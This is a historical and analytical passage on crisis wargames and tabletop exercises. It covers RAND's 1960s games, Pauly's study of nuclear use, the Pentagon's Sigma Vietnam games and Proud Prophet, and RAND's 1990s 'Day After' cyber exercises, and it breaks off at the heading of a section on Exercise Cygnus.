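The players in these three games came largely from RAND, and Averch and Lavin acknowledged that these players lacked the experience of officials. The man whom WGBH interviewed remembered officials playing very differently. He had expected games to reach the brink of nuclear war easily. His first game concentrated on the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, because its organisers assumed that the war would quickly become nuclear. Over many games, nothing much happened there. Control teams tried to provoke the players by feeding them false information about each other, but it rarely worked. He thought that senior officials were cautious even in play and expected Soviet leaders to be cautious too.

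His recollection fits the largest body of evidence. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, examined the declassified records of 26 political-military games played between 1958 and 1972, a period that includes the MIT games. He looked at whether the players in each game used nuclear weapons and how they explained their decision, to test competing theories of why nobody has used them since 1945. Players used nuclear weapons in two of the 26 games. Those who held back did so partly because they feared retaliation, worried about their reputations or preferred conventional weapons.

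The 26 games were nothing like a random sample. Even if they had been independent random draws from a large set of similar games, two cases of nuclear use would put the rate in that set anywhere between about 1% and 25%, so the real uncertainty is greater. The stated reasons may be more useful than the rate. They show which considerations officials raised when they had to justify a decision to colleagues, although a player may give a respectable reason for a choice made on other grounds. Ludvik (2019) points out in *Article Review 120* that the historical answer to Pauly's question is an almost unqualified no. The games are consistent with that record, but this would be expected under several explanations of restraint.

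According to the Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, a notice for one of Pauly's talks, he studied policymakers because research had cast doubt on whether the American public shares a norm against nuclear use, and because the public does not make the decision. This is a good reason not to substitute students or survey respondents for a cabinet, but it does not show how much the groups differ. Someone answering a survey faces no opponent and no colleagues who demand reasons, so the officials' restraint may have come from the setting as much as from who they were. Organisers would have to have both groups play the same game to separate these effects.

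### Results that readers take for policy

Levine's third objection was that if a game result is worded like a confirmed policy conclusion, there is "a substantial chance that it will be so read". Schelling came closest to answering this in his 1987 essay, where he remarked that games let people try policies "they might not yet want to be responsible for proposing seriously". A move in a game is therefore not a recommendation, but someone who sees only the report cannot tell which moves the players meant seriously.

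Ten years after the dispute, Brewer described a case of this kind, although it began with a written scenario. In their speculative book *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrote that Japan would rank third among world powers, after the United States and the Soviet Union, under certain assumptions about world stability and the growth of natural resources. Many readers in Japan missed or ignored these assumptions and concluded that their country would in fact rank third by 2000. Brewer said that nobody knew how to stop eager users from promoting a scenario to support a view they already held. He also thought that many official models and games came after the decisions they appeared to inform, and served to justify them.

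Brewer also criticized how people drew conclusions from games. They focused too much on the outcome, when the sequence of choices was usually more informative, and they generalized too easily from individuals to institutions. A few people around a table may show how individuals argue, but they give little basis for predicting what a ministry will do. Brewer applied this second criticism to a 1971 article by Bloomfield, which suggested that games could help to work out problems that were really institutional.

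Games also tend to make institutions look better prepared than they are, because they leave out inertia. In the AI crisis game, the referees let the hosting companies switch off the servers within four hours. In reality, the government might need that long just to find out who had the authority to sign the order.

### Games run as experiments

Brewer thought researchers knew very little about how much the scenario affects play, and that they could find out by experiment. They might randomly assign some teams a common scenario, others versions based on how each side perceives its opponent, and a third set a version with the facts hidden among irrelevant details.

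Averch and Lavin wondered whether a hot line between two governments might itself speed up escalation, a question that would suit such a test. Suppose eight groups play the same crisis, four with a direct line and four without, and only the four with the line escalate. If the line had no effect and those four groups would have escalated anyway, the chance of randomly assigning the line to exactly those four would be 1 in 70. With only four groups, two with the line and two without, the chance of such a split would be 1 in 6. Results are rarely so clear, and detecting a modest effect would take many more groups.

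The idea dates back to at least 1964, when MIT was running experiments on deterrence alongside its political games. In *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, Niblack and Kanter (1990) designed a crisis game at RAND that they could rerun with key variables changed, and included a system for recording play. War on the Rocks, an online publication on military affairs, reports that analysts increasingly use games designed for repeated play. Jacquelyn Schneider, who ran one series for three years, told the Hoover Institution that she had to publish her design and all her data, which the Defense Department generally does not do, so that others could replicate the series. In the archives, she finds that records of why players acted as they did usually exist only when the control team included a stenographer.

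Repeated games deal well with Levine's objection that one play is only one path, and random assignment can show which of the designers' choices affect the result. But neither method makes the players more like cabinet members, and repetition does not correct an assumption that every version shares. If all eight groups face the same local disadvantage, their demand for reinforcements will look very reliable even though it comes from the scenario.

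Repetition also narrows the players' choice of moves, a drawback Schelling would have noticed. Organisers can reduce this problem by running two kinds of game in sequence. Players in a free-form game might first discover that a foreign government could mistake a server shutdown for an attack. Organisers could then run a shorter game with many groups to test how often a telephone call prevents the mistake.

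## The Pentagon's Vietnam games and Proud Prophet

In 1964, while RAND's analysts were arguing about what crisis games could show, the Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran two games about whether bombing North Vietnam would save South Vietnam. Some of the players were advising President Lyndon Johnson on the same question. The games were part of Sigma, a series on Southeast Asia that ran from 1962 to 1967. Both ended in stalemate, and a few months later the United States began the bombing. In 1983 the Pentagon ran Proud Prophet, a secret game about a war with the Soviet Union, and the defense secretary took part. The game ended in general nuclear war, and participants have claimed that it led the Pentagon to drop several of its ideas about nuclear strategy.

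### How a Sigma game ran

Walt Rostow, the State Department's director of policy planning, was the leading civilian advocate of bombing. North Vietnam now had some industry, and he thought its leaders would want to protect it and would fear that American attacks would leave them dependent on China. He therefore expected steadily increasing pressure to make them stop supporting the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam. Twelve officials under Robert Johnson of the State Department examined this argument on paper and rejected it on 1 March 1964. According to the CIA's history, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, they thought bombing might reduce northern support for the insurgents for a while but would not end the war in the South.

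The agency tested the same argument in SIGMA I-64, which it ran from 6 to 9 April. The game had two moves and three teams of about 15 people each, according to the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. A Blue team played the United States, a Red team played the communist side, and a control team ran the free-form game. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) estimates that each Sigma game took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run.

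Most players in the April game were lieutenant colonels, colonels, brigadier generals and civilians of similar rank, though accounts of the series usually stress its famous players. Senior officials had a separate role. In March 1964, Richard Helms told Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that CIA director John McCone expected to join him on the American side's senior policy team (*Letter to Maxwell D. Taylor from Richard Helms*, 1964). General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, was among the senior officials who commented on the game on its last day.

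The principals themselves played in SIGMA II-64 that September. They included LeMay; General Earle Wheeler, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs; Cyrus Vance, the deputy defense secretary; and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy* records that Bundy had agreed to play when an aide proposed a mid-September date.

### What the players concluded about bombing

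The 1962 game already suggested a long war. Red's players said they had meant to win even if it took years, while Blue had seemed to aim only at not losing. The organisers concluded that American troops sent into such a conflict "will be there for some time".

In the April 1964 game, the Blue team, which included firm believers in air power, escalated its attacks on North Vietnam. Red responded by sending more troops into the South, where an already bad position worsened. By the end, Blue's main options were to greatly expand the war, which the players thought might bring in Chinese forces as had happened in Korea, or to start scaling down its attacks and lose credibility with its allies and opponents. SIGMA II-64 also ended in stalemate. Robert Myers, one of the CIA's participants, concluded afterwards that even five American divisions would not materially change the situation.

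The person playing the president in SIGMA II-64 sent a Marine force to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965 in the game's calendar. President Johnson sent one ten days later, on 8 March. In announcing an event about the games, the Hoover Institution claimed that they had accurately predicted the dates of both the bombing campaign and the Marine landing, but the game's date for the Marines was close rather than exact. The match is also less impressive because the players were choosing their own government's move. A president's advisers who send in the Marines during a game may already be inclined to recommend doing so.

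Predicting the enemy's reaction was harder, and the games did it well. For comparison, American intelligence agencies issued a formal estimate on 9 October 1964, after both games, that North Vietnam would probably respond to gradually increasing air attacks by suspending its military attacks in the South for a time. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented and expected more attacks. According to the CIA history, events had proved the bureau right before the month was over. By late June 1965 the bombing was in its fifth month, and Johnson was close to deciding to raise American troop strength from 70,000 to over 200,000, according to the Pentagon's secret history of the war in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*.

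This comparison partly answers the complaint that the games look accurate only in hindsight, since players and analysts addressed the same question before anyone knew the answer. But Robert Johnson's group had reached the players' conclusion through ordinary analysis five weeks before the April game. The games demonstrated it vividly, though it is hard to identify anything important about bombing that only they revealed.

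### The objections to the games

LeMay furiously charged that the April game was rigged. Schneider and Ganz report a complaint that the games had not given "sufficient weight to airpower". They name Bundy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara among the critics who thought the games useless and biased. McNamara objected that the games put too much emphasis on human emotions and too little on rational calculations of damage.

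LeMay's suspicion had some basis in the design. The referees decided how much damage the bombing did. Intelligence officers sat on all three teams, including control, and most analysts at their agencies already doubted that bombing would work. The games therefore did not independently confirm the intelligence reports. Levine had raised this problem of assumptions returning as results at RAND. Two moves are also too few to show how long a war will last, so any conclusion about a long war came from what players and referees thought would happen after play stopped.

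Advocates of air power could also argue that nobody had tested the campaign they wanted. In November 1964 the Joint Chiefs' representative on a policy group argued that American attacks would have to hit North Vietnam hard to be effective. The group compared a "fast squeeze" of sudden, intensive bombing with a "slow squeeze" of graduated strikes, and the government's 1965 campaign followed the slow option. Gradual pressure failed both in a game and in 1965, but neither failure shows what a sudden, heavy campaign would have done.

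McNamara's objection is weaker. Rostow's whole case was that North Vietnam's leaders would give in because they feared losing their factories. Analysts can calculate how many factories a raid will destroy, but not whether a government would rather lose the factories or the war. Anyone judging the plan had to assume something about the leaders' feelings and aims.

Some of the quoted evidence also proves less than those who cite it suggest. Schneider and Ganz cite a remark by the director of the 1964 game that North Vietnam could probably absorb any amount of punishment from air and commando raids. As they quote it, he meant the punishment that South Vietnam could deliver at the time, which was far less than American bombers could.

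Two CIA officers criticised the April game from the opposite direction. One of them, Harold Ford, later wrote the CIA history. His earlier article, *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, reprints parts of the memorandum they sent McCone a week after the game. They found the game unrealistic and complained that players had too readily assumed that attacks on the North would weaken the insurgency, when its main sources of strength were in the South. They also thought the game had seriously underestimated opposition from Congress, the public and other countries. The final report acknowledged that the plan needed strong public and congressional support, but the officers' warning was sharper.

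### Where the results went

A few weeks after the April game, George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked his superior, Dean Rusk, why the government was considering air attacks when a recent war game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". The CIA history records no answer, and no other significant attention to the result at that level. But Ball already had grounds to doubt bombing before Sigma, because he had studied the limited effects of Allied bombing on Germany during the Second World War. In October he wrote a 67-page critique of the government's policy, which cited Robert Johnson's paper study. Ball recalled that Rusk and Bundy dismissed the critique as a diversion from the question of how to win the war.

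McCone's part is less clear. Schneider and Ganz write that both he and Ball documented how the games had reduced their confidence in strategic bombing. The dates in the CIA history do not fit this well, and McCone continued to believe in heavy bombing after the April 1964 game, though he doubted gradual bombing. On 3 March, before the game, he wrote that bombing the North would not win the war in the South if South Vietnamese politics continued to deteriorate. In May, after the game, he urged that any attack should "go in hard", and argued that air strikes would be more decisive than ground troops and possibly conclusive. In April 1965 he warned that sending ground forces would lead to ever larger commitments, and that the planned bombing was too modest to make North Vietnam yield.

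The games may have had little influence on McCone's views. His former assistant, Walt Elder, recalled that McCone "hated all war games" and went to only one session of SIGMA II-64, because he had heard that the other senior officials would be there.

It is uncertain whether any of the games' results reached President Johnson. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that they got past McNamara's desk to the president, although officials at the State Department and the National Security Council discussed them. But according to *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985), Robert Johnson said that the president had probably read the results of his study, which by his account included a war game, and that others had assured him it was read at the highest levels. He was guessing about the president, and his study was a separate document from the Sigma reports.

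Kempster's article also says Wheeler led the North Vietnamese team. If that is right, one of the most senior American soldiers argued that he would not yield in North Vietnam's place. But it is hard to tell which game Kempster meant, because the article dates it to late summer while calling Wheeler the Army's chief of staff, and its account of the play closely matches the CIA history's description of the April game.

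The White House did receive papers from a later game, which senior officials played in September 1966. The LBJ Presidential Library's *JCS -- SIGMA I-'66, Game Documentation, 9/66* (1966) comes from the National Security File, the files of the president's security staff. The organisers also offered a film summary, according to the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-66 Game Documentation*. The papers' presence in the files does not show that Johnson read them, and by the time of the game American troops had been fighting for more than a year.

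In a better-documented case, officials withheld a similar warning from him. In November 1964 the president asked a group under William Bundy, McGeorge Bundy's brother and an assistant secretary of state, to draw up options for attacking North Vietnam. The group's intelligence panel thought that bombing would probably not work. When the president met his advisers on 19 November to hear about the group's progress, Rusk, McNamara and William Bundy did not mention these doubts. It is therefore plausible that officials also withheld the Sigma results from him, though the CIA history describes no decision to do so.

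### Why the warnings changed so little

Ford blamed the policymakers' self-deception for much of what went wrong. He wrote that they were too sure they would succeed where the French had failed, knew little about Vietnamese history, preferred their own estimates to the analysts', and spent their time on daily tactics. He also thought that analysts had too little direct and regular contact with policymakers. Ford made these criticisms after his own warnings went unanswered, but his article also explains the policymakers' position. They had to act while South Vietnam was collapsing, and they worried more about US standing in the world than about Vietnam itself.

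Robert Johnson admitted that his group had been unable to suggest any other strategy that might have prevented a communist victory. He said that policymakers "felt that they had no alternative", because they would not accept a negotiated settlement that would probably lead to an early communist takeover. When planning began in February 1964, Rusk had told officials not to plan for withdrawal.

A correct warning may therefore leave even a careful official's choice unchanged. Suppose an official is certain that South Vietnam will fall without bombing and counts that loss as 100. Bombing adds a loss of 30 whether or not it works, and it saves the country with probability *p*. The expected loss is 100 without bombing and 30 + 100(1 − *p*) with it, so bombing looks better if *p* is above 30%. If a game correctly lowers the official's estimate of *p* from 60% to 40%, bombing still looks better.

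The official is still harder to persuade if he or she thinks more is at stake. If the fall of South Vietnam would bring down its neighbours and the official counts the total loss as 300, bombing looks better at any chance of success above 10%. The National Security Council wrote this domino theory into policy on 17 March 1964, three weeks before the April game. The CIA's analysts were asked for their opinion only later, and in June they replied that no country except possibly Cambodia would fall quickly.

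The consequences of failure were a better reason to hesitate. Robert Johnson's group had warned that failing after an escalation might be worse than failing without one, because the United States would have committed itself more deeply. If the loss of South Vietnam counts as 150 after bombing instead of 100, the threshold in the original example rises from 30% to about 53%. The players of SIGMA I-64 had ended in this position, where continuing and stopping were both damaging. An official who took that seriously could have changed his mind about bombing without having a plan to save South Vietnam.

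### Proud Prophet

Caspar Weinberger became defense secretary in 1981, when the Pentagon and outside experts were offering competing strategies against a better-armed Soviet Union. He set up a small centre at the National Defense University to advise him privately and chose Phillip Karber, a defense analyst, to run it. Frank Jones of the US Army War College writes in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* that the idea for Proud Prophet came from Schelling, whose proposal for a superpower crisis exercise McNamara had opposed in the Kennedy years. In November 1981 Schelling met Weinberger and General David Jones, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and they discussed testing the country's war plans in a game with the secretary and the chairman personally involved.

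Weinberger agreed to take part on condition that the players didn't know. He feared that his presence would change how they played, or that a leak would alarm the Soviet Union. Karber stood in for him, and Ray Sitton, a retired Air Force general, stood in for General John Vessey, who had succeeded Jones as chairman. Weinberger and Vessey made the final decisions behind the scenes.

The organisers spent a year and a half on scenarios, rules and a trial run. Play began on 13 June 1983 and ran around the clock on twelve days over seven weeks. Several hundred people from the armed forces, the CIA, the State Department and other agencies took part. The Red team used Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Blue used a modified version of the real American plan for nuclear war and followed NATO's three-stage doctrine of direct defence, deliberate escalation and a general nuclear response.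 Schelling directed the control team.

In the scenario, someone released a biological agent in Bonn, the West German capital, and NATO took four days to establish that the Soviet Union was responsible. Soviet and allied forces then attacked West Germany and used chemical weapons on NATO's air bases. When they began to break through, Weinberger ordered limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. Red replied in kind, which stabilised the front, but both sides then used larger weapons and wrecked ports and bridges across Europe. Each side explained its actions over a hot line, but neither believed the other. Strikes on military targets also destroyed parts of cities. Finally Weinberger ordered the general nuclear response, and the game ended with half a billion dead.

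Players in the earlier games that Pauly studied rarely used nuclear weapons. The difference could have many explanations, but the most notable is that Blue in Proud Prophet was following a doctrine that prescribed nuclear escalation if direct defence failed. The game is therefore poor evidence of how often real crises end in nuclear war. It is better evidence about the doctrine, which Weinberger wanted to test because planners had assumed that the Soviet Union would accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike.

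War Room concludes from Red's retaliation that the Americans had misunderstood Soviet doctrine, but Americans were playing the Soviet side too. The game showed that the government's own experts on the Soviet Union did not expect the reaction its war plans relied on. This was important to learn in peacetime, even though only Soviet leaders knew what they would have done.

### Whether Proud Prophet changed American strategy

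The claim that the game changed American policy comes mainly from Paul Bracken, who chronicled it. According to War Room, Bracken wrote in *The Second Nuclear Age* that Weinberger and Vessey found many strategic concepts irresponsible or beyond American capabilities, and that these concepts were "immediately thrown out". They included the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, which means firing missiles as soon as sensors report an incoming attack. Bracken also claims that official rhetoric changed and that Weinberger learned how unprepared the government was for a crisis.

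The available record confirms much less. The Pentagon has declassified the after-action report but blacked out many passages, including the findings and their implications for policy. One observation that remains is that signals one side believes to be simple and clear "are hard for the other side to understand, even in a game". War Room's account of the play and its effects relies mainly on Bracken's book, a 2022 interview with Karber and a magazine article by the journalist William Langewiesche. Bracken and Karber had unusually good access, but both worked on the game, and Karber gave his interview almost forty years later.

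To test Bracken's claim, historians would first need to establish the official strategy before June 1983. Weinberger signed guidance in March 1982 that endorsed planning for a "protracted nuclear war", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*. In May 1982 President Ronald Reagan signed a directive calling for the ability to sustain such a conflict. Historians would also need a later document that abandoned these ideas, and preferably a memorandum or meeting note that connected the change to the game, but War Room cites neither.

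The timing weakens the claim about rhetoric, because Reagan had already said in a radio address in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. According to the National Security Archive, NATO also kept rehearsing its nuclear procedures after the game, including the release of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer 83 that November. Such exercises need long preparation, so this one is little evidence of what Weinberger thought by then, but it does show that whatever he discarded in June had not quickly disappeared from NATO's practice.

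Bracken may well be right that the game changed Weinberger's mind. A defense secretary might naturally lose faith in limited nuclear strikes after ordering one in the game and seeing the result. But a lasting change in American strategy would have required new plans, new instructions to commanders and agreement with allies, and the testimony of two participants is not enough to show that it happened.

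### What differed between the cases

If Proud Prophet influenced its sponsor more than the Sigma games influenced theirs, part of the reason may be that Weinberger had asked for the game. He approved it, set its terms and made its main decisions, so he could hardly dismiss it as someone else's rigged exercise. The Joint Chiefs sponsored the Sigma games through their own agency while urging the president to bomb North Vietnam. When the results contradicted that advice, the generals had a position to defend, and the president had no personal stake in the games.

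Access to the decision-maker is only a partial explanation. McGeorge Bundy played in SIGMA II-64 and advised the president directly, so he could have passed on its results, but he didn't believe them. The president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, did not play in Proud Prophet either. Weinberger had considerable power to change the plans a president would be offered, but he could not settle in advance what the president would choose.

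The timing also favoured Proud Prophet. Weinberger played in peacetime, and could drop one nuclear option from plans for a war that might never come without having to find another way to win. By September 1964, American aircraft had already struck North Vietnam once, in reprisal for reported attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. Johnson was facing an election, and his officials were committed to saving a South Vietnamese government that they expected to collapse. The Vietnam game cast doubt on the whole policy, but after the election William Bundy's group had instructions to recommend how to expand the war, and whether to do so was outside its remit.

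Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, especially when the effect of one game is so poorly documented. Recent games about a Chinese attack on Taiwan suggest that access to policymakers is not enough to change policy. Schneider and Ganz point out that think tanks have run many of these games in public, partly to signal American resolve, and that members of Congress have played in one. The White House almost certainly knew of the warnings about cost and depleted munitions. Yet Schneider and Ganz wrote in September 2024 that the United States had not increased its munitions stocks and that Taiwan had not significantly changed its defence plans.

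## RAND's "Day After" exercises of the 1990s

Few senior officials or company executives can spare as much time as Proud Prophet required. By 1993 RAND was running a much shorter kind of exercise, called "The Day After...", that takes about four hours. A group of advisers faces a future crisis, sees it get worse, and then returns to the present to decide what the government should do now. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues say in *Infinite Potential* (2025) that the method inspired RAND's exercises on AI crises.

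RAND ran an early series for the Air Force on the spread of nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes scenarios in which someone had used nuclear weapons against the United States, an ally or a nonaligned country, and teams had to work out a policy in response. In 1995 Roger Molander and Peter Wilson worked with Andrew Riddile to apply the method to attacks on computer networks in "The Day After... in Cyberspace".

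### Three steps and a draft memo

*Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reprints everything participants received at the session of 3 June 1995. Groups of eight to ten people, each with a chair, played advisers holding a hurried meeting before the president met the National Security Council. They read a situation report and a draft memo to the president, which listed issues and options with boxes to tick and blank lines for additions. They had to improve the memo and recommend a course of action, and the chair took a vote where they could not agree. Several groups worked in parallel and compared results.

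| Step | Date in the scenario | Time allowed | Main questions in the draft memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Day Of | 18 May 2000 | 50 minutes | How to protect American and Saudi networks, and whether to attack Iran's |
| The Day After | 24 May 2000 | 50 minutes | Whether to accept Russian mediation, how hard to strike Iran's networks, whether to close banks and markets |
| The Day Before | October 1995 | 45 minutes | Who should assess the danger, whether to build a protected core network, who should be in charge |

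Molander and colleagues put the present-day step last because they wanted participants to draw up an agenda while the difficulties of the crisis were still fresh. They cited Samuel Johnson's remark that the prospect of hanging concentrates the mind. In this last step, a form of backcasting, participants had to choose measures that a president could order that autumn and say which office should carry them out.

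A Day After exercise stops before the crisis is resolved, unlike Proud Prophet, whose most important result was how it ended. When the second step ends, Iranian forces seem about to cross the Persian Gulf and the American president has left the room to take a call from his Russian counterpart. The participants never learn what happens next, and no referee rules on their advice. This saves hours and avoids disputes about adjudication, but a group with a bad plan gets no sign that it was bad.

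The story also advances the same way whatever the participants recommend. The situation report for the second step opens with decisions the president has already made. He has sent the means for network attacks to the Gulf but ruled out demonstrating them for now, and he has chosen not to reduce the load on power and transport systems. A group that had just recommended a demonstration attack on Iran therefore read that the president had decided against it, and the next disasters followed as scripted. By the definitions used for wargames and related exercises, this is a tabletop exercise.

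Because the story was fixed, every group in a session faced the same second crisis, so differences in their advice could not come from different referees. Molander and colleagues made limited use of this advantage, since they mostly attributed opinions to "several groups" or "most groups" instead of counting votes.

### A war in the Gulf and a train crash in Maryland

The Pentagon set up a board on information warfare in January 1995, and one of its offices asked RAND to help define the problem, focus senior executives' attention on it and involve industry. RAND was to concentrate on defence and avoid the subject of American offensive capabilities as far as possible.

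The designers considered four scenarios: China using network attacks to deter the United States from defending Taiwan, Russian criminals trying to divert nuclear material to Iran, a revolution in Mexico using the internet to turn Americans against intervention, and Iran trying to dominate the Persian Gulf. They chose the Persian Gulf scenario because they expected senior participants to find it the most credible, and because they could reuse a structure they had tested in exercises on nuclear proliferation. They passed over the Chinese scenario partly because they thought it would tempt participants to discuss American attacks.

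In the chosen scenario, oil ministers quarrel in May 2000 and Iran tells the Gulf states to cut production and give up their military agreements with the United States. The telephone network fails in northern California and Oregon. A refinery explodes near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia after its flow controls malfunction. In Maryland, a high-speed train hits a misrouted freight train, killing more than 60 people, and investigators find signs that someone broke into the rail control system. The head of the CIA cannot tell the president whether Iran is testing its capabilities, has begun a campaign, or has already done most of what it can. American opponents of intervention might be behind some of the incidents.

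Six days later, corrupt data has ruined the schedule for sending troops to the Gulf. Cash machines in Georgia have credited and debited customers' accounts by thousands of dollars at random. An airliner has crashed near Chicago after its flight electronics failed, rebels have attempted a coup in Saudi Arabia, and telephones have stopped working in Washington.

RAND first tried the exercise on its own staff in February 1995, then ran it with outside experts, generals, chief executives and officials from across the government. More than 170 people took part. Molander and colleagues say they ran it six times but list seven session dates, perhaps because they did not count one of the trials.

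### Agreement and disagreement

During the crisis, most groups were cautious. Some feared the United States had more to lose from an exchange of network attacks than Iran did, because its economy depended more on computers. Others thought holding back would set a disastrous precedent by showing that such attacks worked. Several groups were willing to press for a quick political compromise inside Saudi Arabia, but most participants thought undermining the Saudi government would betray a loyal ally. Participants broadly agreed that shutting down a threatened system, such as the power grid, would probably do more harm than good.

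In 1995, Molander and colleagues found wide agreement that one office close to the president should coordinate the government's response and begin with an assessment of the risks. The seven teams in the 3 June exercise agreed less about the details. One wanted a new body reporting to the vice president, another preferred the budget office, a third favoured some combination of the National Security Council and the National Economic Council, and a fourth suggested a task force or commission.

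Participants also liked the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a protected core of networks that would keep the country running during an attack. One remark summed up their attitude: "We don't know what it is, but we must have it." Yet one of the June teams thought such a core was neither feasible nor affordable. Another generally wanted the government to leave security to network owners, but made an exception for the core, which it thought the market would not provide.

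Participants disagreed most sharply about intelligence. Some wanted to combine the work of the FBI and the foreign intelligence agencies, because nobody could tell whether the attackers were at home or abroad. Others strongly opposed this on civil-liberties grounds and argued that the police could treat the attacks as terrorism, as they had the Oklahoma City bombing that April.

The organisers' memo helped to produce the agreement. In it, they asked participants whether to set up a risk assessment, build a core network and appoint a senior official to coordinate policy. All three ideas reappear among the report's five recommendations. The exercise's scenario also included a core network, which the government had built in 1999. Participants could reject the memo's ideas or write in others, so their support is some evidence that they favoured these measures, but it does not show that they would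 have thought of them themselves.

### The designers' hand in the findings

Levine's warning that a game's assumptions can return as its findings applies strongly here. Molander and colleagues presented seven features of network warfare that the exercises had "highlighted", including the difficulty of knowing who is attacking, but they also explained how they had written each one into the scenario. For example, participants complained that the intelligence agencies had crippled the president's ability to act by failing to identify the attackers, a failure the designers had planned.

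The designers also changed the scenario between sessions. In early versions, Iran openly moved troops towards Dhahran and was more clearly linked to the attacks in the United States, and many groups recommended major military action. The designers then reduced the open fighting, strengthened the domestic opposition and made the attackers harder to identify. Later groups found it much harder to recommend decisive action.

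This comparison is close to an experiment on how doubt about who is attacking affects advisers, and its result is plausible. But several parts of the scenario changed at once, and the later sessions had different, more senior participants. The comparison also does not show how often real attackers would stay hidden.

In the great majority of groups, participants became more alarmed as the exercise went on. The researchers placed their views on a scale from "not now, not ever" a problem to the belief that a few clever people could quickly bring the country to its knees. RAND's summary for a wider audience, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996), reports the same tendency but acknowledges that the threat was still largely hypothetical.

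The shift is weak evidence about the threat. The designers admitted that they had deliberately packed the most serious candidate threats into a few days, and that there was no body of experience to check them against. People who spend an afternoon reading about crashed trains and failing banks may well come away worried, whatever the real danger. To separate learning from persuasion, RAND could have given half the groups a version in which most attacks failed or engineers quickly repaired the damage.

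A later exercise with a different design had a milder result. In 2002, faculty of the US Naval War College and analysts from Gartner, a technology research company, organised teams of specialists to attack telecommunications, the internet, electric power and finance. The Register's *Mock cyberwar fails to end mock civilization* (2002), an openly mocking article, reported that the three-day exercise fell short of the mass devastation that officials had predicted. This was still only an exercise, but the attackers had to work out how to cause damage, whereas RAND could write it into the story.

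### What changed in Washington

Accounts of the exercise appeared outside RAND. Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (April 1996) described it, and an article by the three researchers appeared that autumn in *Parameters*, a US Army journal. A shortened Czech translation followed, *Nová tvář války* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1997). RAND continued the work in *Strategic Information Warfare Rising* (Molander, Wilson and colleagues, 1998), which still aimed to identify the issues the government needed to decide.

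An effect on policy is harder to establish. In July 1996 President Bill Clinton created the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection to plan the defence of the country's essential networks. One of the June teams had suggested a commission, and this one, like RAND's report, considered tax changes to encourage companies to improve security. In May 1998 Clinton signed a directive that resembled RAND's first recommendation. It created a national coordinator for infrastructure protection, who reported to the president through the national security adviser.

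These resemblances do not show that the exercises led to either decision. Washington Technology (1997) reported that the commission was running its own war games, which the Prosperity Institute had designed. About 60 people from industry and 40 from government formed teams and chose attacks and defences from a menu. The article does not mention RAND. Robert Marsh, the commission's chairman, said that "we have to persuade the private sector there is a potential problem here", which was close to one of RAND's aims in 1995. But the commission needed the help of private network owners, so it had its own reasons to hold such games and to prefer tax breaks to regulation.

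Concern about networks also predated the exercise. RAND's reading list included a 1991 study by the National Research Council and a 1994 report on electronic intruders by the government's communications office. The officials who attended in 1995 may well have carried RAND's ideas into later meetings, but to establish influence, a historian would need firmer evidence, such as a memo about the commission's founding that cited the exercise.

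There is little sign that industry as a whole became more concerned. Chief executives had taken part in May 1995, yet in early 1997 Richard Barth, who handled regulation for Motorola in Washington, told Washington Technology that the commission's work was "not a high priority" for high-technology companies. Barth was only one lobbyist, and he had an interest in avoiding regulation, but Marsh was also still trying to persuade companies that the problem existed.

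### The scenario and later cyber conflict

The scenario's threats were deliberately extreme, so it is fairer to judge it by whether it prepared people for the right kinds of problem than by how well it forecast events. It was right to treat attribution as a problem. The NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and disrupted companies around the world, but the American and British governments did not publicly blame the Russian military until February 2018. The scenario also included an American protest movement that organised itself online and might have had foreign help. Russian operatives later used social media to interfere in the 2016 American election.

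The scenario was much less accurate about physical destruction. In it, a Saudi Aramco refinery explodes. In 2012, attackers whom American officials linked to Iran erased data on about 30,000 of the company's computers, but its oil production continued. Hackers cut off electricity in part of Ukraine in December 2015, and engineers restored it within hours. For at least two decades after 2000, nobody publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had crashed an airliner or a passenger train. Most real operations involved spying, theft, extortion or disruption, and they went on for years without becoming the single overwhelming crisis that RAND's participants faced.

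RAND's groups discussed attacking Iran's networks during the crisis, but the final memo asked only about defence. The agenda for 1995 therefore included nothing on when the United States should carry out such attacks or how others might respond. Most experts attribute a later attack of this kind, Stuxnet, to the United States and Israel. The malware, which damaged Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010, is the best-known early case of physical sabotage by computer.

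RAND's groups argued in 1995 over where crime ended and war began, and a similar question was still open in 2017. In July of that year, the Naval War College brought together 125 players from government and 14 infrastructure sectors for a war game. According to the college's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017), the organisers wanted to know when a cyberattack becomes a national security incident and when the Defense Department should be involved.

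## Pandemic exercises before COVID-19

The single overwhelming cyber crisis in RAND's scenario never came, so nobody could check how well the exercise had prepared people for it. Pandemic exercises can be checked against COVID-19, which reached Britain and the United States in January 2020. Britain had rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in October 2016, and the United States had done so in 2019 in a series called Crimson Contagion. The exercises exposed serious weaknesses that officials had mostly not fixed by the time COVID-19 arrived, but neither tested how to stop a new virus before it spread widely.

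### Exercise Cygnus

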